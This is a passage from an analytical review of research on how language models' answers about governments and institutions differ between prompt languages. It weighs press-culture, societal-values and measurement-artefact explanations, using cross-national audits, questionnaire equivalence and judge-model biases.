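Changing the language alone changed the models' answers but did not, on average, bring them closer to the speakers' own answers. Stating the user's country had only a slightly larger effect, so these models adapted little to a known reader, at least on survey questions. All these prompts were in the matching language, so the study cannot show whether naming the country in English would have worked as well as switching language.

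The reductions look small next to the starting gap of about 0.33, but no single answer can match a population whose members disagree. In the invented example above, even the best single answer, "quite a lot", would leave a gap of 0.23. The reductions also need to be compared with shifts that have nothing to do with culture. Nguyen (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that changing only a prompt's tone could move a model as far as the distance between countries on a map of values.

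The form of the question may explain why Liu and colleagues found a benefit from language and Wedgwood and colleagues did not. Asking for a percentage for each option encourages the model to describe a population, and the language suggests which one. That would make the task more like prediction, which worked best in the table. Successful predictions might also come partly from memory. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) warn in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that models have probably memorised the survey's questions and published results.

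A model may contain knowledge of a society that the language of a question does not bring out. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models gave more local answers when the prompt explicitly described the cultural setting.

Confidence in institutions is harder to bring out of a language model than most other values. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict survey answers, it got much closer to respondents on religion than on institutional trust, where it missed China's strongly above-average level and overestimated India's. The survey is an imperfect measure of trust, since people in China may hesitate to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government. Even so, the evidence for the values view is weakest on institutional trust, which matters most for deference.

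An experiment could separate the effect of the user's country from the effect of the language. Researchers would ask a model about an invented ministry in English and in Chinese, claiming in each language to be from either China or Canada. If the answers varied with the stated country, the model would be adapting to its reader. If they varied with the language, the Chinese text or Chinese post-training would be a likelier cause.

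### Where the values view and the press view disagree

The values view predicts that attitudes will shift together. A language that makes a model more trusting of officials should also make it stress obedience in children and duty to parents. The press view requires only the first of these shifts. So far, attitudes have not shifted together. A model's answers about religion shift readily when the prompt names a country, but its answers about institutional trust do not, which counts against the idea that a prompt evokes a single general outlook. A looser version, in which each value responds separately, is consistent with this evidence but harder to refute.

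Societies whose press and public differ in their attitudes to officials would give a sharper test. Danish journalists have the highest monitorial score in the Worlds of Journalism Study, yet Danes generally express high confidence in their public institutions. A model should therefore scrutinise officials more in Danish than in most languages if it absorbs the press culture, but trust them more if it absorbs the values of the whole society. Both predictions would be reversed for a language with a loyal press and a distrustful public.

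Researchers could also remove the news from one language's pretraining text and replace it with the same amount of other writing from the same society. They would also have to remove news wording copied onto other sites. The model's manner towards institutions should hardly change if the values view is right, but should change clearly if the press view is right.

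## The view that much of the difference comes from the measurement

The press, the developer's choices and a society's values could each cause a model's answers to differ between languages. According to the measurement view, the tests themselves produce much of the difference that audits find, which leaves less for these causes to explain.

A question about "the government" can change meaning when it is translated into German. In American English, the term can include Congress, the courts and every federal agency, whereas the German *Regierung* usually means the chancellor and the ministers. A model could therefore portray the ministers less favourably than the whole state and still be consistent across the two languages.

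Rewording a question can change a model's answer even within one language. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models to take sides on 24 political issues, with three wordings of each question. Every model changed sides on at least one issue, and Mistral 7B did so on 11. A model without a settled view still has to pick a side in such a test, and a small change in wording can determine which one. If it picks one side in Greek and the other in Turkish, an auditor will record a difference between languages, even though different wordings might have reversed it.

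Scoring may also create differences between languages, because the answers are often rated by a judge model that may be stricter or less accurate in some of them. A sceptic can therefore accept every published number and still doubt that models have learned a different attitude to institutions from each language.

### When answers in two languages are comparable

Survey researchers had this problem long before language models existed. They call two versions of a questionnaire equivalent if people with the same attitude give the same answers to both, apart from chance. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* gives the usual model of an answer:

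$$y_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\eta_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the answer of person $i$ in language group $j$, $\eta_{ij}$ is that person's underlying attitude, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the answer. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero.

Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Invariance*, describe three levels of equivalence:

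- Configural equivalence means that the same questions reflect the same attitude in every group.
- Metric equivalence means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age.
- Scalar equivalence means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers safely compare the groups' averages.

If the word for "trust" is stronger in one language than in another, the intercepts on a four-point question might be 2.0 and 2.4. Speakers of the second language would then average 0.4 points higher even if both groups had exactly the same attitudes. An audit of how favourably a model portrays a government in two languages compares averages, so it needs scalar equivalence.

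Even surveys of people rarely reach scalar equivalence. *Life satisfaction around the world* tested a short scale that people within each of six countries, including Canada, India and China, had answered in different languages. The scale did not reach scalar equivalence across languages in any of the six, although it came close in three. People who answer in different languages may also differ in other ways, but these respondents at least lived in the same country.

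Models may be harder to compare than people. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of models' cultural values, cites a comparison of 56 models with human respondents on 29 psychological questionnaires. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content, explained 9 to 16 percent of the variation in people's answers and 81 to 90 percent in models'. If that habit is stronger in one language than another, it will look like a difference in values on a questionnaire.

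But a sceptic can set the standard too high. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index built from the World Values Survey fails strict equivalence across countries, and that its creator rejects the requirement. Anyone who dismisses audits of models for lacking strict equivalence would also have to dismiss much of what is known about differences between human societies. Meitinger and colleagues describe newer methods that tolerate small differences in loadings and intercepts.

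These statistical tests also need many respondents, and a single model is not a population. Auditors therefore mostly use a cruder check. They change the translation, the wording or the questionnaire and see whether the difference between languages remains.

### Neutral texts in 16 languages

Amayuelas and colleagues varied language, wording and model in one design. Their 11 models, from nine developers in five countries, wrote about 74,000 passages in response to prompts in 16 languages. The 14 topics included democracy, immigration, crime and renewable energy. The researchers measured where a model's neutral writing falls between its own arguments for and against something:

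1. They took one combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell. There were 2,464 cells.
2. The model wrote ten passages for the topic, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Each prompt combined a type of text, an aspect of the topic and a phrase that set the stance. One asked for a news article about climate change that focused on mitigation and supported environmental policies.
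3. Three embedding models converted each passage into a list of numbers.
4. For each cell, the researchers fitted a formula that separates the ten passages for the topic from the ten against it.
5. They applied the formula to the ten neutral passages. The average of these scores, standardised and combined across the three embedding models, is the cell's neutral point.

The score for a passage is

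$$s(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-x\cdot\beta}} - 1$$

where $x$ is the passage's list of numbers and $\beta$ is the list of weights that the formula has learned. If the weighted sum $x\cdot\beta$ is zero, the score is 0, halfway between the two sides. If the sum is 2, the score is 0.76, close to the case for the topic.

The researchers then estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in these scores. Almost all the variation within a cell comes from the prompts, since results hardly changed when the team removed the randomness from the models' output. The rest of the variation is systematic differences between cells.

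| Source of variation | Share of all variance (%) | Share of systematic variance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts within a cell | 88.0 | – |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4 | 62 |
| Topic alone | 3.1 | 26 |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4 | 12 |

Both sides of the argument can cite this table. Language matters about five times as much as the choice of model, but both together matter far less than how the request is phrased and which aspect it mentions. An auditor who asks one question once in each language will therefore mostly measure the effects of that question's phrasing and aspect.

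Language explained the largest shares of the variance on democracy (11.4 percent) and gender (11.2 percent), and the smallest on renewable energy (2.8 percent). The widest gap between two languages was also on democracy, where neutral texts were closest to the case for democratic governance in Arabic (0.71) and closest to the case against it in Japanese (−0.96). Chance has probably exaggerated this gap, since it is the largest of 1,680 possible ones.

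The method has its own weakness, because it measures each cell against a separate midpoint between the model's cases for and against a topic. If a model hedges its case against democracy in one language, the midpoint moves towards the case for democracy, and an unchanged neutral text will appear to lean against democracy. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models hedged the case against a topic more than the case for it, and that this gap varied between languages. Some of the differences in neutral points may therefore come from the one-sided texts.

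### Synonyms and translations

Claude Opus 4.7 produced only one translation of the prompts for each language. To estimate how much the choice of words mattered, the researchers used the five interchangeable phrases, such as "about", "regarding" and "with respect to", in their neutral prompts. Changing the phrase moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

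The control rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that a change of language has no more effect than a change of synonym, but other translation choices could still explain the difference. A second translator could also choose different words for the topic, the position to defend, the aspect and the type of text. If three such changes each had the effect of one synonym and were independent, their combined effect would be $0.163 \times \sqrt{3}$, or 0.282, almost exactly the effect of language. The names of the topics matter most because they appear in every prompt of a cell, so their effect does not average out.

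Other evidence suggests that the translations of the topic names were sound. Two independent systems translated the 1,770 phrases back into English, and the researchers' checks agreed in flagging 124 as doubtful. None of these named a topic or a position, and most were the short phrases that set the stance. In 29 cases, a judge model flagged such a phrase as possibly having the wrong polarity, which could blur the difference between the cases for and against.

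The models also resembled one another. On average, a model's pattern across languages and topics had a correlation of 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten. This is evidence against the idea that each developer creates its own differences between languages in post-training, although developers with similar methods could produce similar patterns. But all 11 models received the same translations, so an odd phrase in the Thai prompts, for example, could have pushed them all the same way.

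### No match with values or civilisations

If the differences came from culture, they should resemble known differences between societies. Amayuelas and colleagues compared each language's neutral points with its speakers' answers to the World Values Survey on 11 topics. No correlation was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also grouped the languages by the similarity of their neutral points and compared the groups with Samuel Huntington's map of civilisations, which divides the world into Western, Islamic, Orthodox and other blocs. The most similar pairs were Spanish and Russian, German and Portuguese, Hindi and Swahili, and Greek and Chinese. Across 330 ways of comparing them, the median agreement between the groups and a map of civilisations was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

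This counts most against the values view, which predicts that a language will bring its speakers' outlook with it. But the evidence against it is limited, because with 16 languages a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before any correction, so a moderate link with values could easily have been missed.

The results count less against the press view, because the researchers did not compare them with any measure of press culture. They also dropped "trust" as a topic because it names an attitude rather than a position to argue for. Still, the democracy scores do not obviously support the press view. Chinese (0.05), Russian (−0.02) and German (0.11) have similar scores, although their press cultures are very different. Accidents of translation would not follow cultural differences, so the result fits the measurement view best.

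### New versions of the same questionnaire

Amayuelas and colleagues lacked a second translation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) provide one for a narrower test in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. This questionnaire uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. Each model answered each version four times.

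When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, four to five of the ten pairs of models switched order. Some of these models were nearly tied, so not every reversal means much. The researchers also redrew the list of statements at random 10,000 times to find which differences between languages depended on only a few statements. Thirteen differences did not. Twelve of these were more than twice as large as their variation between repeated runs, so randomness in the models' output is unlikely to explain most of them.

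The team then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations, and 12 of the 13 differences remained. In a further test, they reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score in Spanish was from its score in English. Positive numbers mean the Spanish score was further to the right.

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | All versions reworded |
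|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Only Mistral Large shows the same pattern in every version of the questionnaire. The new translation changed the results less than the rewording did, probably because it left the English questionnaire unchanged. Rewording the English statements moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as most of the differences between languages. Retranslating only the other languages can therefore miss a problem with the English original.

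A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that the type of question also affected results in Switzerland. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on an abstract questionnaire and with centrist parties on 48 real referendums.

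The Swiss government publishes its referendum booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so Barmettler did not have to translate them. GPT-5.4's votes were 98 percent consistent across the four languages, and Mistral Large's were 50 percent consistent. Since both models were given the same official texts, the translations alone cannot explain Mistral's inconsistency. A poor command of Romansh might explain part of it.

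Screening out unstable models can remove most differences between languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested 15 models on 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Only six models passed at least half of the tests for consistent answers under rewording, and these six showed very few differences between languages. This is good evidence for the measurement view in Western Europe but weaker evidence elsewhere, because the press view also predicts small differences among languages whose main countries all have a fairly free press.

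Alali and colleagues found larger differences when they chose languages on opposite sides of a conflict. In disputes between countries with different languages, 36.7 percent of the cases they tested had opposite answers in the two languages. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish over the Aegean islands. Models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, which random translation errors would not produce. This tendency is a problem for the measurement view, though it concerns loyalty to a country rather than deference to institutions.

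### How judge models read different languages

Scoring can create differences even when the answers are equivalent. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judge models 419 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer, first in English and then in Chinese. Switching the language changed 11 to 14 percent of the verdicts, and every judge was more accurate in English. When a judge compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, it usually declared a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so there was no simple preference for English to correct for.

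The problem looks worse with more languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which agreement between judges' verdicts on the same content in different languages averaged only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Instructing the judge in the language of the text does not reliably help either. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which covers 27 languages, reports that doing so raised some judges' scores and lowered others'.

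*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that judges may also be more lenient in languages with little training text. This matters for the press view because auditors could mistake that leniency for favour towards a government. Auditors can hide the language from the judge by translating every answer into English before scoring, but the translation may change the tone.

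The choice of judge also affects the result. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judge models grade the same pairs of passages for and against a topic, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 percent depending on the judge. One judge rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. The neutral point avoids this problem because it does not rely on a judge.

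### Ratings that hardly changed

In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) asked four models to rate the power of the state and of civil society in 12 countries, decade by decade, from 0 to 10. For five of the countries, he repeated the exercise with prompts in a local language, such as Persian for Iran and Chinese for China. The average ratings typically moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, less than the models differed from one another.

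The models often wrote their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language, so the test may have compared English reasoning with English reasoning. If so, a model could still treat institutions differently when it composes a whole answer in Persian. Requiring the models to reason in the language of the prompt would show whether it does.

The task also encouraged stable ratings. The prompts defined what each range of scores meant, and the models had access to their own ratings for earlier decades. Rating a state's power also differs from judging whether it deserves trust, since a harsh critic and a loyal supporter could both give China's government a 9. The result suggests that clear definitions can make answers more consistent across languages, but it is weak evidence about deference.

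### How large a difference should be

A difference between languages should be at least twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved it. The figures from Amayuelas and colleagues give a rough idea of how many prompts this takes. For one model and one topic, language accounts for about 8.8 percent of all variance, including effects specific to that model, and the prompts account for 88 percent. With $n$ independent prompts per language, a typical difference reaches twice its standard error when

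$$\sqrt{2 \times 8.8} \;\geq\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 88}{n}}, \qquad \text{so } n \geq 40.$$

With ten prompts, the standard error is as large as the typical difference. Averaging over many models or topics reduces the number of prompts needed for each one, but then the conclusion applies only to the average.

Adding more prompts cannot correct a bad translation that they all share. Changing one synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units. If a new translation moved it as much, twice that amount would exceed the typical effect of language, 0.284. Averaging over four independent translations would halve the uncertainty to about 0.08. The English version also needs to be averaged over several wordings, since rewording it moved Political Compass scores so much. On that questionnaire, an economic difference of less than about 2.5 points should not count if it comes from a single set of wordings.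 Even GPT-3.5's difference between French and English, the largest in the study, fell from 4.8 to 2.6 points after rewording.

A convincing audit would therefore use about 40 prompts and four translations per language, reword the English original, repeat the test with another type of question, and hide the language from the judge. The difference should have the same direction in all of these variations. Few of the studies described so far come close to this standard.

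Smaller differences can still count as evidence if they follow a pattern that researchers predicted in advance. Random translation errors should not make answers consistently more favourable to governments in languages where the press is less free. But a judge that is more lenient in languages with less training text could produce that pattern if those languages also have a less free press, so an audit has to control for the amount of training text in each language.

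## Whether models favour governments more in languages with a less free press

Waight and colleagues predicted that a model would portray a government more favourably in its country's language than in English, and that the gap would be widest where the press is least free. They tested this first for China and then for 37 other countries.

### Chinese and English answers about China

The team asked each question once in Chinese and once in English, then compared the two answers. An answer's language would show which version of the question it came from, so the team translated each answer into the other language to produce one version of every pair entirely in Chinese and one entirely in English.

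One answer in each version is a translation and may read like one, but using both versions largely cancels the problem. For example, if translation makes an answer sound slightly friendlier to the government, the effect applies to the answer first written in Chinese in the English version, and to the answer first written in English in the Chinese version. These errors offset each other if they are about equally large, which is more likely for Chinese than for a language that the translating model handles badly.

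For GPT-3.5, the team registered the design in advance and used nine research assistants as raters. All were fluent in Chinese and had studied Chinese politics or grown up in China. From each pair of answers, they chose the one that reflected more positively on the country, leader or institution in question, and guessed when they saw no difference. They chose the answer first written in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time on 70 questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time on 191 questions about other subjects, which is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

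To get a sense of the size, suppose that the Chinese answer was clearly more favourable in a share $p$ of the pairs and that the raters guessed on the rest:

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.753, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 0.51$$

The result is consistent with the Chinese answer being clearly friendlier for about half of the questions and no different for the others.

The team then tested more models, using a judge model instead of the human raters. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also somewhat more positive about the United States in Chinese, so part of its gap may come from a generally friendlier tone in Chinese.

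Waight and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size. Their evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two pairs of models, and the models in each pair differ in more than size. The result is still surprising, because larger models transfer facts between languages more easily, and one might expect that to narrow the gap.

Three research assistants labelled a random sample of pairs, and the team used their majority verdicts to correct the estimates for the judge's errors. The corrected estimates were close to the original ones.

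One of the paper's reviewers thought the result was largely predictable because models reproduce their training data. The team replied that the result could easily have been different, since a model uses shared weights for all its languages and post-training also changes those weights.

The choice of model can matter more than the language. The team also compared Chinese answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99 percent of the questions.

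### Questions from real users

People may not ask chatbots the kind of questions that researchers write. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

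WildChat's users are volunteers, so they may not be typical. The team added the other two sites after a reviewer raised this concern, although people on those sites were asking other people rather than a chatbot.

A model's favourable portrayal of the government could also reach readers who don't know that a model wrote the text. In a sample of political conversations in Chinese, half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a text for work, while only 30 percent asked for information or an opinion.

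### From China to 37 countries

To test the idea beyond China, the team needed countries whose own press supplies much of the text in their language. They chose 37 language-exclusive countries with languages that appear in Common Crawl and that GPT-4o could translate reliably. They checked the translation quality by having GPT-4o translate 108 questions into each language and back, then measuring how much of the meaning was preserved.

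They averaged the World Press Freedom Index for 2022 and 2023 because the models' training data ran up to 2023. The table groups the countries by the index's categories.

| Category | Index score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85–100 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | 70–85 | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
| Problematic | 55–70 | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
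| Difficult | 40–55 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | 0–40 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

A few of the language choices are odd. The team used Afrikaans for South Africa, for example, although most South Africans speak other languages at home and much of the country's press is in English.

Most countries had 15 questions about the country itself, 84 about its institutions and 36 about its leaders. The average was about 134 questions per country. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet answered each question in English and in the home language. A country's result is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge found the home-language answer more favourable.

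Each country's result is fairly imprecise. If a country scored 60 percent on 134 independent questions, the 95 percent margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{134}} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 52 and 68 percent. The margin for the difference between two such countries is about 12 points, so the order of neighbouring countries means little.

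Even these margins are too narrow, because the questions are not independent. They come from 19 templates, such as one question repeated for a dozen institutions, and a model is likely to answer similar questions alike. With about seven questions per template and a correlation of 0.2 between questions from the same template, the margin of 8 points would grow to 12. The evidence therefore comes from the trend across all 37 countries.

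That trend was clear in all four models. The less free a country's press, the more often the home-language answer was more favourable to the government. In the freest countries, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be more critical in the home language.

Propaganda alone would not explain the gap in the freest countries. Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that competition between media outlets can create demand for negative news. A model's training data may include far more about a Lithuanian minister's expenses in Lithuanian than in English. Its answers in Lithuanian may then reflect wider coverage of scandals rather than a more critical attitude learned from the press.

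### How well the pattern survives the checks

The trend could appear even if the home-language answers did not differ at all, if English text is more favourable to free countries than to unfree ones. To check this, the team repeated the audit on 30 percent of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. Chinese was meant to be a hard test because Chinese state media also defend authoritarian governments elsewhere, which should narrow the gap. The trend held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the comparison language.

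The result also does not depend on one index. The team tried five measures from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries' political systems. These covered freedom of expression, the regulation of online content, censorship in practice, the state's technical capacity to censor, and how far the media can deliver a single political doctrine. Only the capacity to censor showed a clearly weaker link. This is to be expected, since media freedom can be limited even where the government has little technical means of blocking websites, as in Haiti.

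The team did not report the correction for judge error in this larger audit, where the judge had to read 37 languages. The trend still appeared when the judge read the pairs only in English, and so could not have been more lenient towards Tajik or Urdu. It was weaker for the Claude models when the judge read the pairs in the home language. However, GPT-4o did all the translating and could have softened criticism in languages it handles less well.

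The trend was also much weaker for questions about leaders, especially for Claude. The team thinks this is because Claude avoids judging named politicians. Another possible reason is that the questions usually covered two leaders from the government and two from the opposition. A controlled press should make a model more favourable to the president and less favourable to the president's opponents, so the effects would partly cancel out when averaged. Separate results for the two groups would test this. If a model were more favourable to both, it would be more polite about politicians in general in that language rather than biased towards the government.

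### Newer models

By the time *Nature* published the paper in 2026, developers had largely retired the four models, so the team reran the audit on nine newer ones and published the results as *Cross-National Audit*. A panel of six judge models scored GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4. A single judge scored DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

After two years of better models and more safety training, models still favour governments more in languages with a less free press. In Good Authority, the team shows this for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, across the 37 countries and China. For the newer models, the team reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability in the home language.

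Unlike the old audit, the new one leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent. Excluding these questions makes the comparison cleaner, since a refusal contains neither praise nor criticism. But it probably also removes many of the questions on which DeepSeek is most protective of governments.

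The autumn 2026 audits by Amayuelas and colleagues and by Levy Yeyati and colleagues cannot update the result, because neither examined how models' answers relate to press freedom.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also miss deference that it shows in both. WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. If Claude refuses to criticise Thailand's king in both Thai and English, an audit that compares the two languages will find no difference.

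### What else differs between free and unfree countries

A correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries is very unlikely to be due to chance. But countries with a free press also tend to be more democratic and richer, and their languages often have more online text per speaker. The team's checks vary the comparison language, the measure of press freedom and the scoring, but none of them controls for democracy, wealth or the amount of text.

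Geography makes this worse, because all six countries in the top category are Nordic or Baltic and the ten in the bottom two are all wholly or mostly in Asia. Neighbouring countries share much of their history and often their religion, so the sample of 37 contains less independent evidence than 37 unrelated cases would.

How much another factor matters depends on how closely it follows press freedom. The partial correlation shows what remains of the link once that factor is held constant:

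$$r_{FP\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{FP} - r_{FZ}\,r_{PZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FZ}^2)(1-r_{PZ}^2)}}$$

Here $F$ is favourability in the home language, $P$ is press freedom and $Z$ is the other factor. Suppose the amount of text has a correlation of 0.5 with press freedom and −0.5 with favourability. Controlling for it weakens the correlation between favourability and press freedom only from −0.89 to −0.85. But if democracy has a correlation of 0.95 with press freedom and −0.92 with favourability, controlling for it weakens the correlation to −0.13. These inputs are invented, but they show why democracy is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out.

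It is also hard to say what ruling out democracy as an explanation would mean. V-Dem's main democracy index includes freedom of expression, so the two overlap by definition. An undemocratic state also influences text outside the news, through schoolbooks, official websites and the caution of ordinary people writing online. Holding democracy constant would remove some of the influence that a broad version of the press view covers.

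A few countries in the sample help separate the effect of press freedom from those of elections and wealth. India, Pakistan and Türkiye hold contested elections but are in the lowest category for press freedom. If models favour their governments as much as those of Vietnam and Turkmenistan, press freedom matters more than elections. Japan and Israel are far richer than Haiti and Nepal but are in the same press freedom category as them, so a difference between these pairs would suggest that wealth matters.

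The amount of text could matter because a model trained on little text about a country's politics may give polite generalities, which a judge may find favourable because they mention few scandals. The overall trend did not appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which is evidence against this explanation. The sample also includes languages with plenty of text and an unfree press, such as Turkish and Vietnamese, and languages with little text and a freer press, such as Icelandic and Maltese. A regression could use these differences to separate the two effects, though 37 countries can support only a few explanatory factors at once.

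Survey data hint that public attitudes don't explain why models favour governments more in languages with a less free press. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, compared the press freedom index with surveys of trust in the news in just over 40 countries. After they removed a few outliers, the share of people who trust most news was two to three percentage points higher for every ten extra points on the index. If people who trust the news also trust their government, a model that echoed the public would favour governments more in the languages of freer countries, which is the opposite of what the audits found. This evidence is weak because people can trust the news while distrusting the government it reports on.

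### Languages that several countries share

The sample leaves out Arabic, Spanish, French and most other languages shared by the presses of several countries. These languages would allow a better-controlled test. Researchers could ask about Cuba's government and Spain's, each in Spanish and in English. Suppose the Spanish answer were friendlier to the government than the English one for 70 percent of the questions about Cuba and 48 percent of those about Spain. The language, how well the judge understands it and the total amount of Spanish text would be the same for both countries, so none of these could easily explain the 22-point difference.

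The most likely cause would then be what has been written about each government in Spanish. The two countries would still differ in democracy and wealth, but comparing several Spanish-speaking countries could partly control for that. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against the press explanation, because Cuban outlets supply a small part of all Spanish text, and Cuban exiles and foreign newspapers also write about Cuba.

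The team's side study of vaccination schedules suggests how much sharing a language reduces a country's influence on models' answers. The researchers asked models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose. They looked at doses for which the country's official advice differs from that of the United States. They estimated that GPT-4o gave the country's recommended age 8 percent of the time if the country had 60 percent of the language's speakers, and 16.8 percent of the time if it had 98 percent.

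This supports the assumption behind the choice of language-exclusive countries. It also shows that a national institution's influence can be weak even under good conditions, since the models most often gave the American schedule regardless of the language.

### Several languages under one state

Pakistan allows the reverse comparison, because several languages there share one government and one press freedom score. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, tested 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. They adapted the Political Compass to Pakistan, and three native speakers per language checked the translations. They also had four models write news headlines for and against positions on 11 topics, including blasphemy laws, policing and freedom of the press.

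The models leaned towards the liberal left overall but used more authoritarian framing in the regional languages. GPT models moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages. This shift fits the trend across the 37 countries, since Pakistan is in the lowest category for press freedom. A national press freedom score can't explain any differences among the five Pakistani languages, because it is the same for all of them.

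Those differences could still come from the press. The index rates whole countries, but an Urdu newspaper in Karachi may face different pressures from a Balochi one in Quetta. Pashto is also a major language of Afghanistan, Punjabi and Sindhi have speakers in India, and Balochi has speakers in Iran, so a model may have learned these languages partly from other countries' media. The languages also differ greatly in how much text they have online.

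Nadeem and colleagues used the original Political Compass in English and the adapted one in the Pakistani languages, which weakens the comparison with English because the statements changed along with the language. The comparison also relies on only one response per model, statement and language, and on scores from a classifier that may be less accurate in Balochi than in English.

A model can also score as authoritarian on the Political Compass without favouring the government, because the social axis includes statements about abortion, same-sex relationships and the death penalty. A religious opponent of Pakistan's government, for example, could score as highly authoritarian. For a proper test, researchers could ask models the questions from the 37-country audit in all five languages and measure how much independent and government-controlled news each language has online.

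### A country whose press changed

Comparing one country with itself over time would hold more factors constant than comparing it with other countries. Turkey suits this test because Turkish is spoken mainly there and the government closed many news outlets after the failed coup of 2016. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on Turkish web text from the years before the coup and another on the same amount of text from the years after it, then give both copies the same post-training.

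Online writing changes everywhere over time, so the researchers would also need a neighbour whose press changed less, such as Greece. The effect to look for would be

$$\Delta = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}})$$

where $T$ is how favourably the model portrays Türkiye's government in Turkish, and $G$ is how favourably it portrays Greece's government in Greek. The press view predicts a positive $\Delta$. A result near zero would suggest that the trend across countries comes from lasting differences between them, such as wealth or religion.

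A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because the coup attempt itself changed what people wrote about. The researchers could remove articles about the attempt and ask the models mainly about institutions it did not involve, such as the health ministry.

### How models rate press freedom itself

If models learn to criticise from a free press, they might also be too harsh on countries with a free press. Loaiza and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they asked six models the 117 questions behind the World Press Freedom Index for each of 180 countries, such as what influence the government has on editorial boards in Uruguay. The researchers then turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, largely as the index does.

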